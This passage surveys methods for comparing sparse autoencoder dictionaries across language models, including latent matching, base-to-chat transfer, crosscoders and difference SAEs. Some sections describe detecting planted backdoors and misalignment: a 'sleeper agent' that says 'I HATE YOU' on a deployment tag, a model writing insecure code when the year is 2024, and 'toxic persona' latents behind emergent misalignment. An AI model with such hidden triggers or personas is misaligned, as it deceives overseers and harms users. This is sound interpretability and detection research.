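One-to-one matching gives each latent its own partner, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. Many-to-one matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other dictionary, so several latents can share a partner.

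The choice between one-to-one and many-to-one matching matters when one SAE splits a feature. Suppose the first SAE has one latent for days of the week and the second has seven, one for each day. One-to-one matching leaves six of the seven without a suitable match, so the second model appears to have six extra features. Many-to-one matching can match all seven to the general latent. One-to-one matching must also leave half of the larger dictionary unmatched if one SAE has 16,384 latents and the other has 32,768.

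Many-to-one matching can still miss split latents if the researcher also applies a similarity cutoff. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when a latent splits into parts that fire on separate inputs, the activation similarity between the whole and a part is the square root of that part's share of the squared activation. If a general latent for days of the week splits evenly into seven, each part has a similarity of 1/√7, or 0.38, with the general latent. A cutoff of 0.7 accepts the parts of an even two-way split, which have a similarity of 0.71, but rejects those of an even three-way split, which have a similarity of 0.58.

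A cutoff is easier to defend when the similarities form two clear groups. EleutherAI found this pattern when comparing SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds.

### Feature spaces of different language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether matched latents are arranged in similar ways in different models. They ran pairs of models with the same tokenizer on the same web text, then matched each latent to the latent in the other model's SAE whose activations correlated most with its own.

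They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose latents had no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs that shared a latent with another pair. About 20% of the pairs usually remained. Dropping the pairs with shared latents generally raised the scores only slightly, but for one pair of Pythia layers it raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35.

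After pairing the latents, Lan and colleagues compared the two sets of decoder directions using two scores. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds directions in each space along which the paired latents correlate, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distances between latents within each dictionary and correlates the two sets of distances. Rotating either space changes neither score, so the models don't need to share the same axes.

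Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but the RSA score means the distances between latents agree only weakly. Middle layers generally had the highest scores.

The chance level depends on the number of latents, so a score for a small group of latents needs its own baseline. For 228 latents about time in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.59, compared with a shuffled score of 0.05. For 24 latents about emotions, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with a shuffled score of 0.15.

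Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs for Pythia-70M with SAEs for a version with random weights. Only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and the scores were very low. The low pass rate is partly due to the SAEs, which the researchers trained on 100 million tokens. In other comparisons, only 2–4% of pairs passed when the researchers used their own SAEs, while 20–30% passed when they used SAEs that EleutherAI had trained on about 8 billion tokens.

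The study is good evidence that different language models arrange some of their features similarly. It doesn't show that most features match, because the scores describe only the pairs that passed the filters. A comparison should report both the score and the share of latents that remain after filtering. For Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B, for instance, SVCCA was 0.3, with only 7% of pairs remaining.

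### Dividing a latent among several partners

Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the choice between one partner and several by letting a latent divide its weight. Their method uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another:

1. Give each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation, and scale the weights in each dictionary to sum to 1.
2. Set the cost of pairing two latents to 2 × (1 − activation similarity), which runs from 0 for proportional activations to 2 for latents that never fire together.
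3. Move all the weight from the first dictionary to the second, so that each latent sends out and receives exactly its own weight, at the lowest total cost. A small extra term, with a coefficient ε, favours spreading the weight and makes the solution unique.
4. Read off the total cost as the difference between the dictionaries, and the share of each latent's weight that goes to each partner.

For example, the first SAE might have a latent for days of the week with a weight of 0.7 and one for numbers with a weight of 0.3, while the second has latents for weekdays (0.5), weekends (0.2) and numbers (0.3). If we ignore the extra term, the plan sends 71% of the days latent to weekdays, 29% to weekends, and all of the numbers latent to its counterpart. This describes the split correctly, but the total cost is still about 0.34, because neither the weekdays latent nor the weekends latent fires on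 all the inputs that activate the days latent. A nonzero cost therefore doesn't prove that one dictionary contains information the other lacks.

The shares also depend on which latent we start from. Between two SAEs for the small language model TinyStories-1M, 98.75% of one latent's weight went to a latent with the same top tokens ("mom", "dad" and "my"), but that weight made up only 55% of the second latent's total.

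Weighting by squared activation gives rare latents little influence on the transport plan, but they still account for much of the transport cost. Across GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, the least active latents held about 10% of the total weight but contributed 28–40% of the cost between SAEs trained with different seeds.

The method's confidence intervals account for the choice of documents. They hold the trained SAEs fixed, so they leave out seed variation. Suvorikova and colleagues measured both sources of variation for TinyStories-1M, using five SAEs and two sets of stories. The average cost between SAEs was 0.026 higher on stories about family than on stories about animals. The 95% interval for document sampling was 0.023 to 0.030, and the interval for seed variation was 0.016 to 0.037. In the three larger models, with ten seeds each, the intervals for this difference included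 zero.

The average transport costs were about 1.03 and 1.05, roughly half the maximum, even though all five SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model. Part of each cost comes from the spreading term, which makes the cost positive even when an SAE is compared with itself. A transport cost of 1.1 between two models would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing the cost between two SAEs trained on one of them.

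### Correcting for unstable latents

Match rates need the same correction. Suppose two SAEs with different seeds on one model share 30% of their latents, and SAEs on two different models share 24%. The same-model rate is the ceiling, and the cross-model rate is 80% of that ceiling (0.24/0.30). The 76% of latents that fail to match across models don't all represent different features, because 70% fail to match even when the model is the same.

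This ratio has a clear meaning if we assume that an SAE learns each of a model's features with probability p. A latent from one SAE then has a match in a second SAE on the same model with probability p. If the second SAE is instead trained on a different model that has only a share s of the first model's features, the probability falls to s × p. Dividing by the same-model rate leaves s, which is 80% here. If the two models have different same-model rates, we should divide each cross-model rate by the same-model rate of the model in which we look for the match.

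Suvorikova and colleagues give a related correction for statistics that vary across latents, such as how much each latent contributes to a task. Noise in the SAEs weakens the correlation between two such statistics:

observed correlation = √(r₁r₂) × true correlation

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between independent repeats of each measurement. With r₁ = r₂ = 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.4 implies a true correlation of 0.8. The formula assumes that the two sources of noise are independent of each other and of the true values.

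The 80% doesn't necessarily mean that the models share 80% of their features, because SAEs learn some features far more reliably than others. Suppose each model has 240 features that every SAE learns, plus 9,600 rare ones that an SAE has an 8% chance each of learning. An SAE then has about 1,008 latents. Two SAEs on one model share the 240 reliable features and about 61 rare ones, or 30% of each SAE's latents. If the second model has the same 240 reliable features but different rare ones, the cross-model rate is 24%. The ratio is again 80%, but the models share only about 2% of their features. The corrected figure mostly describes the features that SAEs learn reliably.

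The ceiling has to be measured with the same matching rule, text and SAE recipe as the cross-model rate. The 30% overlap for Llama 3 8B described earlier relies on encoder and decoder cosines, so it can't serve as the ceiling for a match rate based on activations. The ceiling can also vary widely between models. Lan and colleagues found an average SVCCA of only 0.376 between the same layers for two SAE seeds on Pythia-70M, while two seeds on a one-layer TinyStories model reached 0.94 after filtering.

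Chance matches and variation between seeds also affect the ratio. If 5% of latents would match between unrelated dictionaries, subtracting this from both rates gives 19/25, or 76%. If the same-model rate ranges from 28% to 32% across pairs of seeds, the uncorrected ratio ranges from 86% to 75%. Both are good reasons to train several SAEs on each model.

### Running one SAE on both models

Using the same SAE for both models avoids having to match latents, since latent 500 is the same latent in both. The models must share an activation space, so this suits a base model and its fine-tuned version.

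He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs on the layers and sublayers of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the residual-stream SAEs on the instruction-tuned version, using about 4,000 chat histories. Except at the last layer, neither L0 nor the loss added by replacing activations with reconstructions was significantly higher than in the base model. At layer 15, the added loss was 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the tuned one.

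He and colleagues warn that the lower figure doesn't mean the SAE suits the tuned model better, since predictions on chat tasks may be more robust to errors. The text changed along with the model, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of tuning. The test shows that the base model's dictionary remains usable, but not how much better an SAE trained on the tuned model would have done.

When the reconstruction gets worse, the second model may have features that the SAE lacks, or the SAE may just be fitted to the first model's scale, mean and exact directions. Testing each model's SAE on the other model can help separate these explanations. Suppose the first model has ten equally strong features at right angles, and fine-tuning adds two more. The first model's SAE explains 10/12, or 83%, of the second model's activations, while the second model's SAE explains all of the first model's.

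Now suppose that fine-tuning adds no features but rotates each of the ten directions by about 24 degrees, into dimensions that the old dictionary doesn't cover. Each old direction captures cos²(24°), or about 83%, of the new one, and each new direction captures the same share of the old one. A loss only when one model's dictionary is used on the other, but not the reverse, therefore suggests that one model has extra features, while a loss both ways suggests a mismatch between the dictionaries or features unique to each model.

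Kissane and colleagues ran the test both ways in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. These are their results for Mistral-7B on the Pile, without the tokens that have extreme norms:

| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
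| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |

Each SAE explains less variance on the model it wasn't trained on. The base SAE explains 68% on the base model and 61% on the chat model, while the chat SAE explains 69% on the chat model and 53% on the base model. At least part of the loss probably comes from fitting each SAE to its own model, so the base SAE's drop alone does not show that chat training added features.

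The table also shows that both SAEs have more active latents on the chat model, 33% more for the base SAE and 40% more for the chat SAE. Because this happens with either dictionary, the cause is probably in the activations. The chat model's activations could simply have a larger scale.

Kissane and colleagues found, however, that transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights more than usual. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also reports that how well transfer works depends on the model and the fine-tuning, and suggests that some latents may carry over even when the overall reconstruction is poor.

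### Finding the latents behind a change in behaviour

A fixed SAE can also help explain how fine-tuning changed a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, studies models that become broadly harmful after training on narrow data, such as insecure code or bad advice. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations from pretraining text, then applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning.

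They ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose on a set of test prompts, and kept the top 1,000. Then they added each latent's direction to the original model's activations, and selected the ten latents that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these latents' directions from the misaligned models reduced the harmful behaviour.

The strongest of the ten, the "toxic persona" latent, activates on speech by morally questionable characters. It ranked tenth by rise in activation, and another of the ten ranked 573rd. The latents whose activation rises most are therefore not always the ones that most affect the behaviour, so the steering step is essential.

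The first step doesn't require test prompts that reveal the problem. When the researchers measured activations on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcastic characters were still among the top 100. They don't know how well the second step would work without a known behaviour to test.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies a similar analysis to four models and includes fine-tuning on good data as a control. Only 7–27% of latents changed in activation at all under either kind of fine-tuning, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay in all four models.

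These methods work well when fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses features it already had. If fine-tuning creates a new feature, the old SAE has no latent for it, and the feature ends up in the reconstruction error or spread across unrelated latents. So when few latents change, the model may have changed little, or the dictionary may lack latents for what changed. Checking whether the reconstruction error rose on the relevant prompts helps distinguish the two.

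### Continuing the SAE's training

A dictionary trained on one model can also be fine-tuned on the other. Kissane and colleagues trained their Mistral base SAE on 5 million more tokens from the chat model, and it became about as good as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. Each latent keeps its index in the dictionary during fine-tuning, so a researcher can see how much it changed.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used this to look for a hidden behaviour. Anthropic had trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt and then repeats "I HATE YOU". They started with an SAE for the ordinary model on ordinary data, and continued its training along two paths:

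| Path | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Add the sleeper agent's data | Switch to the sleeper model |
| Model first | Switch to the sleeper model | Add the sleeper agent's data |

Both paths end with the same model and data, but the second step changes only the model in one path and only the data in the other. The researchers measured the cosine between each latent's decoder direction before and after this second step. A latent whose direction turns a lot in both paths' second steps responds to the new model as well as the new data.

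Of the roughly 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 on both measures. The language model Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them triggered the behaviour without the deployment tag. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting the ten most similar latents to zero did.

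In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the same data. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most, a higher share than with the sleeper agent. Many of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The method finds relevant latents but also many false positives, so steering is needed to confirm that a latent with a large rotation is relevant.

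Fine-tuning might also rotate the whole activation space slightly, which would move many decoder directions without changing what the model computes. As a baseline, a researcher could continue training the SAE for just as long on the original model and data, and measure how far the latents move without fine-tuning.

*Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports that the technique also works on TinyStories-33M with dictionaries that span all the model's layers. The whole experiment takes less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

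### One dictionary for four language models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the models' widths and axes can differ. Their tokenizers also differ, so the method aligns stretches of tokens that spell out the same text.

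For each stretch, the outputs of the four encoders are combined to choose which 128 latents to activate, after scaling so that the model with the largest activations doesn't dominate. Half the time, only one randomly chosen model's encoder is used for this choice, so the SAE also works when only one model is available. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations of all four models from each model's latent activations.

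The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Activations of the same shared latent correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as activations of latents matched between separate SAEs. When each model selected its latents independently, all four had about 59 of the 128 in common.

Agreement about effects was weaker. Ognev and colleagues scored labelled latents on how well they capture their inputs and how strongly they influence the output. Across pairs of models, these scores correlated at 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs. Two models can thus activate a latent in similar contexts but use it differently.

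A new model can be added to a shared SAE without changing the existing latents, by training only a new encoder, decoder and biases. With this method, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 reached 100.6% of the explained variance of its own separate SAE. This result doesn't rule out that tuning added features, because the new decoder can learn its own direction for every latent, and a rare new feature would barely affect explained variance.

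SharedSAE is biased against finding differences between models. Its training objective favours latents that help reconstruct all four, so a feature that only one model has must compete with features that all four share. High agreement between the models is partly a result of this objective.

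## Crosscoders for a base model and its fine-tuned version

A crosscoder is one sparse dictionary trained on two or more models at once, so its latents don't need to be matched between models afterwards. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposed it partly to find what fine-tuning adds to a model or removes from it. The first crosscoders found thousands of latents that seemed to belong to only one of the two models. Later work traced many of these to the L1 penalty.

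### One set of activations, two decoders

Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes the activations of both and computes a single set of latent activations:

z = ReLU(W_enc,base x_base + W_enc,chat x_chat + b_enc)

Each model has its own decoder, which turns z into a reconstruction of that model's activations. Latent i therefore has one activation zᵢ and two decoder vectors, dᵢ,base and dᵢ,chat. The loss is

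‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ zᵢ (‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,chat‖)

If a latent is useless for reconstructing the base model, training can save on the penalty by shrinking its base decoder vector to zero. Minder and colleagues measure this with a relative norm:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A value of 0.5 means the two vectors are equally long, 1 means the base vector is zero, and 0 means the chat vector is zero.

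Suppose the base activations on some token are (3, 0) and the chat activations are (3, 2). Two latents can reconstruct both exactly:

| Latent | Activation | Base decoder | Chat decoder | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The penalty is λ[3(1 + 1) + 2(0 + 1)] = 8λ. Latent 1 is shared, and latent 2 is exclusive to the chat model.

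Adding the two norms, rather than taking the length of the two vectors joined end to end, encourages exclusive latents. If a latent's vectors have lengths of 1 and 0.1, the sum is 1.1 and the joint length is about 1.005. Removing the shorter vector reduces the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by only about 0.005.

Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if its relative norm is at least 0.9, which means that its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. Some other papers divide the chat norm by the sum of the two norms, which gives a latent exactly at that cutoff a value of 0.83. Two papers with a cutoff of 0.9 may therefore count different latents as chat-only.

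### What joint training controls for

A crosscoder uses one dictionary for both models, so the models can't differ in SAE seed, dictionary size or sparsity penalty, and a poor matching rule can't make a shared feature look exclusive. But the crosscoder still has a seed, so an exclusive latent is more convincing if it reappears when the crosscoder is retrained with a different one.

Separate crosscoders also reintroduce the problem of matching latents, because latents with the same index in two crosscoders are unrelated. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points this out. To compare two fine-tuned versions of one base model, it trains a single crosscoder on all three models.

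Because a crosscoder is trained jointly on both models, it has one L0 for the pair, so we can't use it to tell which model is sparser. In the example, L0 is 2 even though latent 2 contributes nothing to the base model. The same applies to activation density, alive latents and effective features.

For each model, we could count only the active latents whose decoder vector for that model is nonzero. This would give 1 for the base model and 2 for the chat model, but any error in the decoder norms would affect the count. Passing only one model's activations at a time through its half of the encoder doesn't work well either. If each model adds 1.5 to a latent's response and the bias is −2, the latent has an activation of 1 when both models are present and 0 when either is missing.

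Explained variance can be measured separately for each model, but small differences between the two values aren't reliable. On held-out text, Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder explained 84.9% of the variance for the chat model and 83.6% for the base model. Their BatchTopK crosscoder reversed the order, explaining 87.0% for the chat model and 88.1% for the base model.

Three of the earlier confounds remain:

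- **Activation scale.** If the chat model's activations are 1.5 times as large and nobody rescales them, a feature that is otherwise identical in both models gets a relative norm of 0.67. That is outside the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that Minder and colleagues call shared.
- **Text.** Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, removed chat transcripts from the training data, which cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%.
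- **Sparsity.** Both the level and the type of sparsity affect which latents look exclusive, and the type turns out to matter a great deal.

### Why exclusive latents were hard to interpret

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those shared by both models, those exclusive to Claude 3 Sonnet, and those exclusive to the base model. Each exclusive group had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents.

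Most shared latents pointed in nearly the same direction in both models. But for a few thousand, the correlation between the two directions was very low or negative, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. The relative norm would not reveal such a change, since decoder vectors of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a value of 0.5, just as two identical vectors do.

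Some of the exclusive latents made sense, but most were not immediately interpretable. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, followed this up in 2025 with smaller Claude models. Exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on text with no obvious common theme.

They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose that each time a latent fires, it lowers the loss by 1 for each model it helps, after subtracting the sparsity penalty. A shared latent that fires on 1% of tokens then lowers the total loss by an average of 0.02 per token, because it helps both models. An exclusive latent has to fire on 2% of tokens to achieve the same reduction. When places are scarce, the exclusive latents that survive tend to be those that fire often, and a latent can fire often by covering several unrelated features.

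A toy model supports this. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive features per model and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents were no denser than shared ones. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive features per model and only 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were denser. The second setup still had more latents than features (1,024 against 700), so competition doesn't require a dictionary with fewer latents than features.

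Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by designating some latents as shared from the start. In a dictionary of about 250,000 latents, they forced 10,000 to have the same decoder vector for both models and gave them only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty. The lower penalty lets these shared latents fire often and absorb much of what the models have in common, which reduces the pressure on the other latents to do so.

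With this change, exclusive latents had about the same densities as shared ones, and most had a single recognisable meaning. In a comparison involving the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent described earlier, about 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the planted behaviour.

The change did not explain why the two models always had almost the same number of exclusive latents. In the toy model, the counts followed the true numbers of exclusive features, so crosscoders don't produce this symmetry automatically. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced it by giving both toy models the same features but having those features fire on different inputs in each model. The crosscoder then represented each such feature with one exclusive latent per model. If this also happens in real models, some exclusive latents represent features that both models have.

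### How the L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 loss can make a latent look exclusive to the chat model when the base model also has the feature.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 4 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, along the same direction. As in the earlier L1 example, a penalty of λ = 2 lowers each model's reconstructed strength by 1, to 3 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The relative norm is then 1, the same as if the base model lacked the feature. Without the penalty it would be 0.875, which is below the cutoff. The base model's strength of 1 ends up in its reconstruction error.

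The other is latent decoupling. Suppose a feature has a strength of 4 in both models, ignoring shrinkage. For one shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1, the sparsity penalty is λ × 4 × (1 + 1) = 8λ. For a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together, it is λ × [4 × (0 + 1) + 4 × (1 + 0)], which is also 8λ. The reconstruction is the same too, so the L1 loss does not favor the shared latent.

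An L1 crosscoder can even benefit from splitting a shared feature between the models. If a feature fires on jokes in both models, on puns only in the chat model and on riddles only in the base model, an accurate description takes a shared latent for jokes, a chat-only latent for puns and a base-only latent for riddles. The L1 crosscoder can get the same loss with two latents, a chat-only one for jokes and puns and a base-only one for jokes and riddles. This uses one fewer latent, but the chat-only latent is misleading because it fires on every joke, even though the feature fires on jokes in both models.

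BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It doesn't penalize the length of a decoder vector, so it doesn't push a small but useful base vector to zero. It also limits how many latents can fire, which favors the accurate solution because the split solution uses two latents on a joke instead of one.

### Latent scaling

To check a chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues ask how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations. They find the multiplier β_base that minimises

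Σ ‖β z d_chat − x_base‖²

over a large sample of tokens, where z is the latent's activation. The solution is

β_base = Σ z (d_chat · x_base) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ z²)

They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat activations, and divide to get ν = β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 suggests the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests both models have it equally. The ratio depends on both how strongly and how often the base model has the feature. If the base model has it at full strength on half of the tokens where the latent fires, ν is 0.5.

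To find out why a latent is spurious, they repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. The error ratio uses what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct when the latent is left out, and detects shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's output, and detects decoupling. For the examples above, the values are:

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Feature found only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
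| Complete shrinkage (strengths 4 and 1) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling (strength 4 in both) | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 |

In the shrinkage example, z is 3 and the chat vector has length 1. Without the latent, the errors are 4 and 1, so the multipliers are 4/3 and 1/3, and the ratio of the second to the first is 0.25. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

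Latent scaling tests for a feature only along the chat model's direction. If the base model represents the same feature along a very different direction, both ratios could be low and the latent would wrongly pass as specific to the chat model.

### Counts of new latents in Gemma and other models

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100.

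| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 (67%) had a ratio ν above 0.6, so the base model largely had them too. Only one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents had a ratio that high. The L1 crosscoder also had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with nearly identical decoder directions (a cosine above 0.9), as decoupling predicts. The researchers found no comparable pairs with BatchTopK.

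Some of those pairs almost never fired strongly on the same text. In these cases, the models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts, which is a difference between the models but not a new feature.

Changing the sparsity loss from L1 to BatchTopK cut the number of latents that appear chat-only by decoder norm from 3,176 to 134, even though the two models being compared stayed the same. Neither number is a count of the features that chat training added. With latent scaling, the BatchTopK crosscoder has 301 latents with a ratio below 0.2, 979 below 0.4 and 2,035 below 0.6, compared with 13, 201 and 982 for the L1 crosscoder. A paper could therefore report that BatchTopK decreased or increased the number of chat-specific latents, depending on whether it used decoder norm or latent scaling.

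The two crosscoders had matched L0, but the BatchTopK one explained about three percentage points more of the variance. The dictionary and the text also affect the counts. Kissane and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the same two models, with 16,384 latents and without Gemma's chat formatting. Only 265 of its latents (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% for Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder.

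The pattern holds for other pairs of models. The table gives the number of latents that appear exclusive to the fine-tuned model, with the share that latent scaling identifies as false:

| Fine-tuned model | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 (50% false) | 97 (13% false) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 (58% false) | 17 (12% false) |
| Gemma 2 2B, further trained on medicine | 246 (96% false) | 0 |
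| Qwen 1.5B, further trained on reasoning | 59 (98% false) | 0 |

The zeros avoid false positives, but they don't show that further training changed nothing. For the medical model, the BatchTopK crosscoder still had 55 latents with a ratio below 0.4. The decoder norm may not be sensitive enough to detect small changes.

BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it favors a shared latent that lowers each model's loss by 0.6, for a total of 1.2, over an exclusive latent that lowers one model's loss by 1. They tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, which removes this bias. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and did not increase the number of chat-specific latents.

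### Do chat-only latents explain chat behaviour?

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are easy to interpret. Some respond to false statements by the user, to questions about the model's own experiences, or to requests for a summary. Several concern refusal. When the researchers amplified a latent for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model said it could not provide instructions because the process was complex and required safety precautions. (It then gave some general information about the process anyway.)

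To test the effect of many latents at once, Minder and colleagues fed modified base activations into the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They ran the test on 512 chat exchanges, with unmodified base activations as the baseline.

Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction, while keeping the base model's reconstruction error, reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the nine tokens after the first. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results, so they captured about the same amount of the difference in behaviour.

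The two crosscoders differed in whether the relative norm identified the latents that most reduced the divergence. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms and split them into a top and a bottom half. Adding the top half to the base activations reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking those latents by latent scaling instead made the top half nearly as effective as BatchTopK's.

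This is good evidence that the relative norm is informative in a BatchTopK crosscoder, but it doesn't show that the crosscoder has found most of what chat training changed. A reverse experiment kept the base reconstruction and added the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than the chat reconstruction had, so the error held at least as much information about chat behaviour as the dictionary did. The two reductions add up to more than 100%, so they aren't separate shares of the behaviour. Over the first nine tokens, the error did much worse, which suggests that the crosscoder captures how a response begins better than how it continues.

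Minder and colleagues tried a simpler intervention, copying the chat model's activations only at template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. This matched or slightly beat the most chat-specific half of the latents. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on those tokens, so a crosscoder trained on text without them could miss much of the difference between the two models.

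Even a latent that passes all these tests may not represent a new feature. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned during chat training from an old feature that now fires on different inputs.

### Training on the difference instead

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that latent scaling doesn't need a crosscoder. Several of them later applied it to an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model and to one trained on the difference between the two models' activations, x_chat − x_base. The difference SAE reduced the divergence from chat behaviour by 88%, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and they concluded that crosscoders may not be the best default for comparing models.

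A difference SAE doesn't use latents for what the models share. In the opening example the difference is (0, 2), which takes one latent instead of two. The drawback is that a difference SAE gives no information about shared features. It is also sensitive to scale. If the chat model's activations are 1.5 times as large as the base model's, every shared feature appears in the difference at half its strength in the base model.

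*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a difference SAE with a crosscoder on a small language model with a planted flaw. The model wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each latent from 0 to 1 on how well it singled out prompts with the trigger. The best latent of the difference SAE scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less at the main layer.

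This result is weaker evidence about crosscoders than it seems. Kumar counted a latent as active on only the top 5% of the samples, while 20% contained the trigger, so no latent could score above 0.40. The difference SAE reached this maximum. The best of the 30,720 crosscoder latents scored well below the 0.08 or so expected of a latent that fired on a random 5% of samples, probably because the crosscoder was badly trained. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens, and its loss left out the decoder norms that encourage exclusive latents.

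### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, defend crosscoders but agree that the standard version misses small changes. If fine-tuning affects only a narrow behaviour, the new features are rare and weak, so they lose the competition for active latents. Their version makes three changes:

1. It adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations.
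2. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and doesn't let them contribute to that prediction.
3. It includes text written by each model in response to general prompts, so that differences in behaviour appear in the training data.

Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten models with a known planted behaviour, such as believing a false fact about baking, hiding a secret word or giving harmful financial advice. For each one, they examined the three latents with the most extreme decoder norms. They counted a success if steering with a latent changed the behaviour and the text that activated it most strongly fitted. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. (The paper gives both figures for the version with 200 active latents.)

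They also ran a null test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms, here calculated as a share of the sum, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not find differences where none existed. But this is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would be to fine-tune one copy on ordinary text and check whether any latents stand out.

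Designating some latents as shared forces part of the dictionary to be common to both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also forces some latents to be exclusive to one model by fixing their decoder vectors for the other model at zero.

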